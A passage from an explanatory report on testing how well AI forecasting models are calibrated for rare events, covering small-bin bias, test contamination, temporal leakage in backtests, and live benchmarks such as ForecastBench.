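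Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy as the second model, but its calibration error was 51 points. It was one of the two best models on ConfidenceBench, so a model's calibration on one set of questions is a poor guide to its calibration on another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones, which could explain much of the difference.

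The way the organisers chose questions also makes models look overconfident. They accepted a question for review only if several frontier models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Choosing cases by their outcome creates the same bias as in the forecaster's dilemma. The bias should be strongest for the models the organisers used as a filter and weaker for later ones.

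Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, avoided this bias by recording the probabilities first. In August 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unresolved conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and told it to include only those it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated a probability for each one and then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. A proof-checking program verified the solutions.

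| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

No answer key existed and the model's own work supplied the outcomes, so this is not strictly a held-out test. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Its probabilities still helped to rank the conjectures, since it resolved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. The request for 100 conjectures with at least even odds may have pushed the model to exaggerate. It also ruled out any probability below 50%, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about small probabilities.

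### Nearly empty bins

The last row of the table contains one conjecture, which the model failed to resolve. The measured gap is therefore 90 percentage points, but a single failure is weak evidence about forecasts of 90%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) has a similar case in one of its tests, where the lowest confidence bin for Anthropic's Fable 5 held only one answer, which had a confidence of 40% and was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem, with almost all its answers in the bin from 90% to 100%.

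Small bins also make calibration error look larger than it is. The gap in each bin counts as positive whichever way it goes, so chance deviations don't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten forecasts of 50%, the average gap is about 12 percentage points. With 100 such forecasts, it is still about 4 points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) showed that this bias grows with more bins or fewer forecasts. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the bias can lead people to choose the wrong model.

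The bias is especially large relative to small probabilities. Suppose a bin holds n independent forecasts of probability p, and np is less than 1, so that the model expects less than one event. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the average gap is

2p(1 − p)^n.

When a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 forecasts of 2%, the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency averages 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the forecast. Usually no event happens and the gap is 2 points. If one happens, the observed frequency is 5% and the gap is 3 points. An analyst who treats any large gap as proof of miscalibration will reject too many good models, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns.

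Statisticians can correct for this bias by subtracting f(1 − f)/(n − 1), an estimate of what chance contributes, from the squared gap in a bin with n forecasts and observed frequency f. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) notes that meteorologists proposed this in 2012. The correction works on average over many bins but hardly helps with a single bin that has almost no events. With 50 forecasts of 1% and no event, f is zero, so nothing is subtracted and the squared gap stays at 0.0001. With one event, the corrected value is −0.0003, which is impossible for a squared gap.

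A low overall calibration error can also be misleading when events are rare. *EVEREST* (Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček, 2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.016 for a small, specialised model that forecasts strong solar flares up to 72 hours ahead. How good that score is depends on how common the flares are in the test data. If they occurred in 1.6% of cases, a model that always predicted a 0% chance of a flare would get the same score.

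### Ultra-rare diseases

Testers can partly overcome the shortage by collecting rare cases from archives. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (August 2026), Jiang, Fu and colleagues drew a random sample of 2,000 cases from a database of 10,374 patient records with confirmed diagnoses. In 939 of these cases, the patient had an ultra-rare disease, one that affects fewer than one person in 100,000. Each language model received a list of the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, then named up to five possible diseases and gave a confidence level for each.

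The open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the correct disease first in 40.6% of cases with less rare diseases but in only 4.3% of cases with ultra-rare ones. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.42 to 0.73. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was around 80% in both groups despite the large difference in accuracy.

The model's stated confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Among the ultra-rare cases, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. For average token probability, the figure was only 36%, so a doctor who relied on it would have tended to trust the wrong answers.

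An error this large can be detected from a few cases. If a model's stated confidence is 77% but it is right 4% of the time, about three independent cases are enough on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the stated figure. Showing that a system is reliable can take far more. The best system in the study, a program that compares a patient's findings with disease profiles, was right about 81% of the time on the tenth of ultra-rare cases where its first choice was furthest ahead of its second. Jiang and colleagues calculate that certifying an accuracy of at least 80% would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases, and the whole database has 4,780. The number is so large mainly because 81% is so close to 80%, and certifying 70% would take only about 500 cases.

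There are several reasons to treat the rise from 0.42 to 0.73 as a rough estimate:

- The sample covers few diseases. Whether a diagnosis is right depends strongly on the disease, so Jiang and colleagues estimate that the 939 ultra-rare cases are worth only about 270 to 320 independent ones. In the full database, a single disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, makes up more than a third of the less rare cases.
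- Experts compiled the findings after the diagnosis, so the lists are probably more complete than what a doctor would know at a first appointment.
- Stronger models were more accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning ranked the correct disease first in 22.4% of the ultra-rare cases for which it returned an answer, so its confidence may also have been less inflated.

Collecting rare cases also makes them far more common in the sample than in any ordinary clinic. Almost half the patients in this sample had an ultra-rare disease. The sample can show whether a model's diagnoses are right 80% of the time when it gives them an 80% chance, but not whether one patient in a thousand has a disease when the model gives it a 0.1% chance. Testing that would require many ordinary patients, nearly all without the disease.

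### Time series models and the 1% quantile

Held-out data are much more plentiful for time series, because any part of a series that the model has not seen can serve as a test. In *Beyond Accuracy* (October 2025), Adler, Chang and colleagues tested five time series foundation models on six datasets. The largest dataset, hourly counts of online reviews, provided 360,490 forecasts. For each quantile from 10% to 90%, they compared the share of outcomes below it with the stated probability. The average gap was mostly near or below 5 percentage points, except for monthly patent counts, where it was between 15 and 26 points. Apart from the patent data, the models were not generally overconfident. Adler and colleagues think this is because developers train them directly to predict quantiles, whereas language models learn to predict text.

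The forecasts overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Each covered 64 hours and the next began at most eight hours later, so most hours appeared in several forecasts. The review data still contain almost three million hourly counts. About 3,000 of them should exceed a correct 99.9% quantile, which would be plenty for a test even after allowing for correlation. But Adler and colleagues evaluated no quantile beyond 10% and 90%, and they leave the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles to future work.

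*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, from November 2026, tested more extreme quantiles for four of its 14 models. The errors mentioned earlier for the 1% quantile, 15.4 points for Sundial and 13.3 for the small version of Chronos-T5, are more than ten times the stated probability. At the 99% quantile, the two models were off by 12.8 and 6.6 points, respectively. Chance cannot explain such large errors, because if a 1% quantile is correct, seven or more of 50 independent outcomes will fall below it less than once in a million tests. Sundial's poor calibration was also clear from common outcomes, since its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

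The error of 1.0 point for Chronos-2 and Moirai-Base is harder to interpret. The study included only datasets with at least 50 forecast windows, which are stretches of a series that the model has to forecast. At a given horizon, 50 windows give 50 outcomes, so the share below the 1% quantile can be 0%, 2%, 4% and so on, but never 1%. Even a perfect model would therefore have an error of at least one point. The table shows how this improves with more windows, assuming they are independent.

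| Windows | Outcomes expected below a correct 1% quantile | Average measured error of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.2 points |
| 200 | 2 | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.25 points |

A poorly calibrated model can also get the best possible result with 50 windows. If 3% of outcomes fall below the model's 1% quantile, there is a 56% chance that at most one of the 50 will fall below it. If the true share is 5%, the chance is still 28%. Fifty windows are therefore enough to detect a 1% quantile that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not to confirm that one is right.

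Most of the study's 42 datasets were larger, and 35 had at least 200 windows. If the windows were independent, chance would give a perfectly calibrated model an average error of at most about half a point across the collection. Some of the 1.0 point is therefore probably real miscalibration, although dependence between windows makes it uncertain how much.

Pooling the outcomes at different horizons gives the tester more data. If each of the 50 windows covers 48 hours, there are 2,400 outcomes, and 24 should fall below the 1% quantile. Errors in the same window tend to be correlated, however. If their average correlation is 0.1, the 2,400 outcomes provide about as much information as 420 independent ones, which is still more than eight times the 50 outcomes available from a single horizon.

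But pooling can hide errors that differ from hour to hour. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the small version of Moirai had a pooled error of 0.8 points, averaged over the quantiles from 10% to 90%. Its errors at particular hours reached 38 points, but they went in opposite directions and cancelled out when pooled. The same model looked well calibrated overall on air pollution data, but when it forecast pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Checking each hour or kind of situation separately reveals such errors, but it leaves few outcomes in each group, which is the problem that pooling was meant to solve.

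Splitting small datasets can also create spurious patterns. The November study measured how much calibration varied with the forecast value, then repeated the calculation after shuffling the results among different series. For datasets with fewer than 50 windows, the variation was 6.3 points in the original data and 4.3 points after shuffling, so about two-thirds of the apparent pattern was noise.

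### Test questions in the training data

A held-out test is valid only if the model has not seen the answers, and developers train language models on so much of the web that the training data may well include a published test. A model that has memorised an answer will be correct and confident, so its calibration looks good on the test, but this does not carry over to new questions. ConfidenceBench keeps its questions private for this reason. Scale Labs keeps an additional private set for Humanity's Last Exam to measure how far models have overfitted to the public questions. The organisers also removed public questions whose answers were easy to find with a web search.

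Test cases are harder to keep out of a model's training data when they are rare. A tester can write new arithmetic questions, but there may be only a few published patients with a given ultra-rare disease, and a language model's training data may include all of them. Jiang and colleagues measured a related problem in their program that compares findings with disease profiles. Some profiles drew on the same publications as the patient records in the test. Without any correction, the program ranked the correct disease first in about 49% of ultra-rare cases. This fell to 25.6% when the researchers removed findings that only the patient's own case report supported, and to 5.2% when they removed every finding that the report supported, although this stricter rule also deletes genuine medical knowledge. The program was right in 23% of 243 ultra-rare cases from three independent collections, which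 suggests that the milder correction gives a better estimate of its accuracy.

Contaminated models can still score worse than others. Adler and colleagues note that two of their five models, Moirai 2.0 and YingLong, had been trained on the shopping data used in their test. These two had the largest calibration errors on that dataset, 4.5 and 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for the others. One dataset with 70 series is weak evidence, but it shows that testers cannot simply assume that contaminated scores are too good and adjust them downwards. For questions about past events, later news articles in the training data can reveal the outcome even if the test itself is kept out, a problem known as temporal leakage.

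## Backtesting on past events and the leakage of outcomes

In a backtest, a model forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened. This is faster than a live test because the outcomes are already known. If ten useful outcomes arrive each month, a live test needs about six years to show that a 0.1% forecast is too low for events that happen 0.5% of the time. In a backtest, a tester can collect forecasts for 100 banks in each of 30 past years and compare all 3,000 with the outcomes on the same day. If the true risk of failure is 1% a year, about 30 of those forecasts would be for banks that failed.

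Weather services do the same with reforecasts, but a physics-based model that starts from a past day's observations has no access to the next day's weather. A language model may have access to the outcome through its training data or a web search, and this temporal leakage can make it seem better at forecasting than it is. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found problems with the choice of questions, the search results, the stated knowledge cutoffs and the practice of writing questions from news reports.

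### Questions that could have only one answer

A backtest needs questions with known outcomes, and this requirement can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows the test date can deduce this without forecasting.

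When a backtest leaks the outcome of a question about a rare event, the leaked answer is usually yes. Halawi and colleagues' 2024 dataset contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved that early if a war had begun. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

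These shares are large compared with the number of rare events in a typical test. Suppose a tester collects 100 questions from 2021, each about an event with a 1% chance per year of happening before 2036. By 2025 about four of the events have happened, and only those four questions have known answers. A model that correctly gave a low probability to all 100 would appear wrong on all four, while a model that had learned to answer yes whenever the outcome was already known would get a perfect score.

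The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. This removes the leak completely, but it also excludes questions with distant deadlines, including many about catastrophes.

### Search results with later knowledge

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, testers usually set the search engine's date filter to exclude pages from after the simulated forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. With Google's filter, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major information from after the forecast date, and searches for 41% returned a page that directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were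 81% and 55%. These figures are approximate because a language model judged the pages, and it agreed exactly with human judges on 76% of a sample.

One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search results included a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. Another result was a 2016 article whose text did not reveal the outcome, but the list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. For another question, a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Search results can also reveal that an event did not happen. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran before 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 with no war in it.

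On 93 questions from 2025 that had a page with the answer, the model's average Brier score was 0.242 when it received only clean pages and 0.108 when it received pages with major leaks. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Since the researchers selected questions with a leak, the difference measures how much a leak helps when there is one, not the average effect over all questions.

Search results can reveal later events even when every page is correctly dated, because the search engine may rank pages highly for what happened afterwards. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous in the COVID-19 pandemic. In a backtest of pandemic forecasts, such results would give a model a hint that no forecaster had in 2018.

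Testers can add more filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with four layers. The search engine filters by date, a language model discards pages whose content is too recent, other data tools return only values from before the date, and the system blocks the websites that settle the questions. Some leaks still get through such defences. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed another system's filter and found later facts in 137 of them (1.37%). If a model reads 50 results per question and the leaks are independent, about half the questions would have at least one. In practice leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so fewer questions would be affected, and many leaked facts would not settle the answer.

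Filtering can also make a model look better than it is. An article that its publisher later updated may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome, and discarding it removes misleading evidence that a real forecaster would have seen.

A dated archive, which keeps pages as they were on a certain day, avoids both later edits and this side effect. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such archives but did not test them. The ranking problem remains if a present-day search engine chooses the pages. Simple keyword matching would avoid it, though it finds worse pages. An archive also cannot remove what the model learned in training.

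### What the model remembers

Events after a model's knowledge cutoff should be safe for backtesting, but published cutoffs are unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. When Paleka and colleagues stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting. This may have been a guess, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. System prompts can also contain later facts. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff. It is safer to use only events after the model's release date, provided that the company does not update the system prompt.

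For earlier events, testers often tell the model to ignore everything it knows from after a certain date, but this works poorly. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 2 transcripts of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked which risks each company faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. In a backtest, these answers would have looked like accurate forecasts of a rare event. The model also picked the winner of very close US congressional elections 70% to 80% of the time. Telling the model not to use later information did not eliminate the leaks. Hiding company names was not reliable either, because the model could infer 70% of them from the rest of the text.

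In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an instruction helps. Nine models answered 201 questions that had resolved before all their cutoffs and 276 that resolved afterwards. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups. The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data did not, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

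### Questions written from news reports

Forecasting platforms have a limited supply of questions, so some researchers have language models write new ones from news articles. The answers also come from the articles, which mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues quote a question from one such dataset about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand, and the answer is yes because the question came from a report of the discovery. By their estimate, which they call subjective, over 90% of the questions in the dataset are overly specific in this way.

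A model can exploit the pattern without knowing anything about the events. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the dataset's earlier questions and gave it no news. It answered more than 80% of the later yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting platform.

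This bias is especially bad for testing small probabilities. A model that gave the Detroit event a one-in-a-million chance might have been right, but a test full of such questions would make it appear to greatly underestimate the probabilities of rare events. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, because the tester has selected the cases by their outcome. Some researchers balance the answers by adding slightly altered questions whose answer is no, but the share of events in the dataset then depends on how many altered questions they add, not on how often such events happen.

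News reports also leave out some rare events. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer is zero.

### Why leakage should matter most for rare events

People write far more about crises than about near misses and quiet years, so a model's recall is probably best for crises. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) come closest to measuring this in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had risen or fallen that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They measured recall as the total probability the model assigned to "up" and "down".

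Recall here measures how confident the model is in its answer, whether or not the answer is correct. For days following company news, average recall peaked at 0.88 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by about 318% in a day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The model's answers about share prices did help to predict the actual returns. Recall was much lower for a similar question about companies' investment spending, but peaked in 2008, the year of the financial crisis, and in 2020. In both tests, recall fell to nearly zero after the model's cutoff.

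Memory is also worth far more when a rare event happens than when it doesn't. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original error, and the Brier score squares it. If the forecast would have scored b without leakage, the leak therefore improves the score by

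b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w).

A model that moves its forecast only halfway to the outcome gets 75% of the benefit of perfect memory. For a forecast of 1%, b is 0.98 if the event happens and 0.0001 if it doesn't. If ten of 1,000 such events happen, perfect memory of the 990 that don't happen improves the total score by about 0.1, about a tenth of the improvement from perfect memory of one that does.

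Those ten events also provide nearly all the evidence that a low forecast was too low. If the model has memorized a few of them, the tester loses much of that evidence, even though leakage affects less than 1% of the questions.

The claim that leakage distorts results most for rare events is an inference from these points, because none of these studies compared leakage on one-in-a-hundred events with leakage on common ones. In the nearest test, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents were the same for both copies, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. With 64 documents per question, the leak improved the Brier score by 0.128 on the fifth of questions where the copy trained without outcomes had made forecasts furthest from the outcome, and by 0.010 on the fifth where its forecasts had been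 closest. The number of documents per question was random, so heavier coverage of surprising events does not explain the difference. Outside the experiment, such coverage would probably make the difference larger. However, the original model had been uncertain about all these questions, so they were not rare events in the sense used here.

Other results weaken the inference somewhat. On the most surprising questions, the copy with the outcomes moved only 16% of the way towards them, compared with about 50% elsewhere, although by the formula even 16% gives 29% of the full benefit. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false recall was the main reason models' forecasts differed from market prices, and that it did more harm than having no memory of related facts. For example, a model that confuses two banks may forecast a failure that never happened. The training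 data may also contain little about the failure of a small local bank, so leakage is probably worst for famous crises.

### Ten rare events, three of them remembered

Suppose a backtest has 1,000 independent questions about events, each with a true probability of 1%, and ten of the events happened. The model understates the risk fivefold, so it would give each event 0.2% if it had memorized no outcomes. But it has memorized that three of the ten happened, and it gives those three 99%.

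| | No memory | Three events remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 0.2% | 1,000 | 997 |
| Events these forecasts imply | 2 | 2 |
| Events that happened among them | 10 | 7 |
| Evidence for 1% over 0.2% | 3,400 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| Brier score over all questions | 0.00996 | 0.00698 |

The remembered events move to the top right corner of the reliability diagram, where they look like three excellent forecasts of 99%. Each event that leaves the group of low forecasts divides the odds against the model by five. If the model remembered a fourth event, the odds would be only about 5 to 1, below the tester's threshold of 20 to 1.

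Smaller errors are easier to miss when some events are removed. If the model gave each of 1,000 possible events a 0.5% chance, it would expect five to occur. Ten or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a tester who saw ten would reject the forecasts at the usual 5% level. If three of those ten were removed, the tester would see seven among the remaining 997. Seven or more would occur by chance 24% of the time, so the tester would have no evidence of a problem.

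The Brier score is even more misleading. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event 1% would score 0.00990, clearly worse than the model that remembers three outcomes. Correcting the model's fivefold error would improve its score by only 0.00006, while remembering the three outcomes improves it by 0.003, almost 50 times as much. A tester who used this score to choose between models would therefore choose the one that remembered the most outcomes.

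A tester would probably be suspicious if a model gave forecasts of 99% for events that nobody foresaw. A fainter memory of the outcome is harder to notice. If it raises a forecast from 0.2% to 5%, the new forecast looks like the judgement of a skilled analyst who saw that a bank was in trouble, but the event is still removed from the group of low forecasts.

The tester could use a recall question like the one Gao and colleagues used to find the cases the model remembers, and then exclude them. If the model mostly remembers failures, however, excluding those cases leaves the same seven events among 997 questions. To avoid selecting by outcome, the tester would have to exclude whole groups, such as every bank in 2008, and would lose many of the rare events.

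Errors in the answer key can have the opposite effect, as they can in held-out tests. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1% to 5% when a search-based system decided how generated questions had resolved. Even a 1% error rate would double the apparent frequency of the events considered here.

### Dating each claim in the model's reasoning

One way to detect leakage is to check the model's stated reasons. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, February 2026) introduced a method that splits a model's reasoning into single claims and searches for the earliest date on which each became public. The method estimates each claim's influence on the forecast by having the model forecast with different subsets of the claims and measuring how much adding that claim changes the score on average. The leaked share is the fraction of the total influence that comes from claims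 not yet public on the forecast date.

They also built a system that removes late claims, searches for older evidence to replace them, and makes the final forecast using only the question and the approved claims. The table shows its effect on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs. Both versions used date-filtered search.

| Model | Leaked share without the check | Leaked share with it | Brier score without the check | Brier score with it |
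|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.158 | 0.161 |

The scores became slightly worse, as expected if leaks had contributed to the earlier accuracy. On 827 other questions, which resolved after all the cutoffs, the leaked share was 17% to 19% with date-filtered search alone and 3% to 4% with the check added. The models could not remember these outcomes, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the leaks to the search results.

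The method can check only the claims a model writes down. Li and colleagues found that about 99% of the reasoning from models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events, yet these models benefited more from leaked knowledge than other models. In the checked system, the final forecast also comes from a model that may have memorized the outcome. In the worked example, the check would catch a statement that a bank failed in 2009 but would miss a forecast of 5% that cites only the bank's old accounts, even if the model picked out the worrying figures because it had memorized the outcome.

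Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, trained models to avoid late claims. For each question, the model writes several answers. If any answer contains a late claim, the reward for every answer depends only on how few late claims it contains. Accuracy is rewarded only when none of the answers contains a late claim. Across tests on stocks, athletes' salaries and court cases, this cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. The stock test covered the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so it included at least one rare shock. But the reward again depends on the listed claims, so a model could earn it while still using remembered outcomes that it doesn't mention.

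### Adjusting the score

In August 2026, Zhang and Stadie's *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* proposed leakage-adjusted scores, which correct a backtest's result without changing the forecasts. Testers commonly compare a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff and treat a large gap as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison between older and newer questions for five leading models, but used only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the models still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. A model knows more about the world close to its cutoff, and this legitimate advantage produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest's forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish leakage from this advantage, even with unlimited questions.

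The tester therefore needs an outside reference, which can be either the cutoff or a similar model that cannot know the outcomes. Background knowledge should become outdated gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there indicates leakage. With a comparison model, if the tested model gains more on the older questions, the difference is an estimate of the leakage, and the tester adds it to the Brier score.

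On current models, the first approach found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, based on 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. The second found no significant leakage in five models, but it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.1 or larger. In the worked example, the three memories changed the average score by 0.003, which would be far too small to detect. Even an exact correction to the average would not show which events the model had remembered, so the tester still could not tell that the forecasts of 0.2% were five times too low.

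### Models trained on dated text

The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models with 4 billion parameters and saved a version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. A tester can ask the 2019 version about 2020, since its training data should contain nothing about the pandemic.

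On seven tests of common sense and basic knowledge, the 2024 version averaged 58.1%. Gemma-3-4B, a model of about the same size with no date limit, averaged 69.2%, and the older LLaMA-7B averaged 66.1%. The gap with Gemma was small on everyday physical reasoning (78.9% against 80.0%) but large on easy science questions (54.4% against 81.8%). Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding leakage reduces performance very little and that larger models and more data can close most of the gap. That may be true, but their models are far smaller than the ones people now consult for forecasts. A backtest of a small date-limited model shows whether that model is calibrated, but it is weak evidence about the calibration of a leading model with different training.

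Dated models can be used to measure how much hindsight helps. *DatedGPT* (2026) used several of them to choose stocks from news headlines and compared them with versions that had seen text from later years. Hindsight raised the average return from 0.283% to 0.330% for one model and from 0.059% to 0.097% for another. These returns came from ordinary trading, so they don't show how much hindsight helps with crashes.

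The way training text is selected can also leak outcomes. As Sarkar and Vafa point out, a collection of old news about companies that still exist leaves out the ones that failed. A model trained on it would learn that companies rarely fail, even if every article predates the forecast.

The biggest limitation for rare events is the short period these models cover. If each version forecasts the following year, the series covers the 12 years from 2014 to 2025, which include one global pandemic and no worldwide banking crisis like that of 2008. An event expected once in a century has only an 11% chance of occurring in 12 years, and 12 years without an event rule out only annual risks above about 22%. An earlier series of dated models, ChronoGPT, starts in 1999 and so covers the 2008 crisis, but its 2024 version averaged just 48.9% on the same seven tests. Events that can strike many companies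 or countries each year provide more cases, though several cases can share one cause.

Testers have to use events from after a leading model's cutoff to ensure that it has no memory of the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the cutoff. They note that the usable period is shrinking because developers release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster. For GPT-5.5, whose cutoff is December 2025, a three-month margin leaves about nine months of events by December 2026. Among 100 banks that each have a 1% annual risk of failure, the expected number of failures in that time is less than one.

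## Live forecasting tests and how long they take

A live test records a model's forecasts before the events happen, so the model has no outcomes to remember or look up. This removes the main weakness of backtests, but the tester has to wait for the outcomes. Current live tests rank new models within ten days and produce a more reliable ranking after 50 days. They would probably take between ten months and several years to expose errors in forecasts below 1%.

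The organisers of a live test write questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. Each model submits a probability by a due date, and the organisers store it until the question resolves. The model can search the web freely because the outcome is not yet known. But it may find other people's forecasts, which has caused most of the dispute about the best-known live test.

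### ForecastBench

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions, split evenly between dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a probability.

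A new entrant appears on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days. After 50 days it joins the main leaderboard, which also includes market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs the benchmark, chose this delay because rankings on market questions are fairly stable by then. According to *The copier line*, about 70% of entrants in the top quarter at 50 days stay there.

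These delays are acceptable for a ranking by average score, but that score hardly reflects errors in small probabilities. Even if a model gave 1% on all 225 questions and the true probability was 3%, the test would have only about as many outcomes as it needs to detect the error, which is about 230 by the earlier counting method. A real round contains far fewer questions with 1% forecasts.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news and uses one language model to combine forecasts from several others. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, and the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between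 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

A p-value of 0.41 means the data don't contradict equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are equally accurate. FRI described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

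### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered the questions once, working largely alone. They normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, and both practices help. The AI systems have kept improving since then and have answered different questions. FRI adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time.

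The human sample is also small, with only 39 superforecasters. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, compared with more than 3,000 for some AI entrants. *The copier line* checked whether the humans had received an unusually favourable mix of questions and found almost no effect. That makes the comparison fairer, but with so few questions, luck could still have a large effect on the humans' score.

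Good Judgment's other main objection was that the systems may simply copy the market. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. To find out how much copying could explain, *The copier line* analysed 423,396 resolved market forecasts. On ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, the results were:

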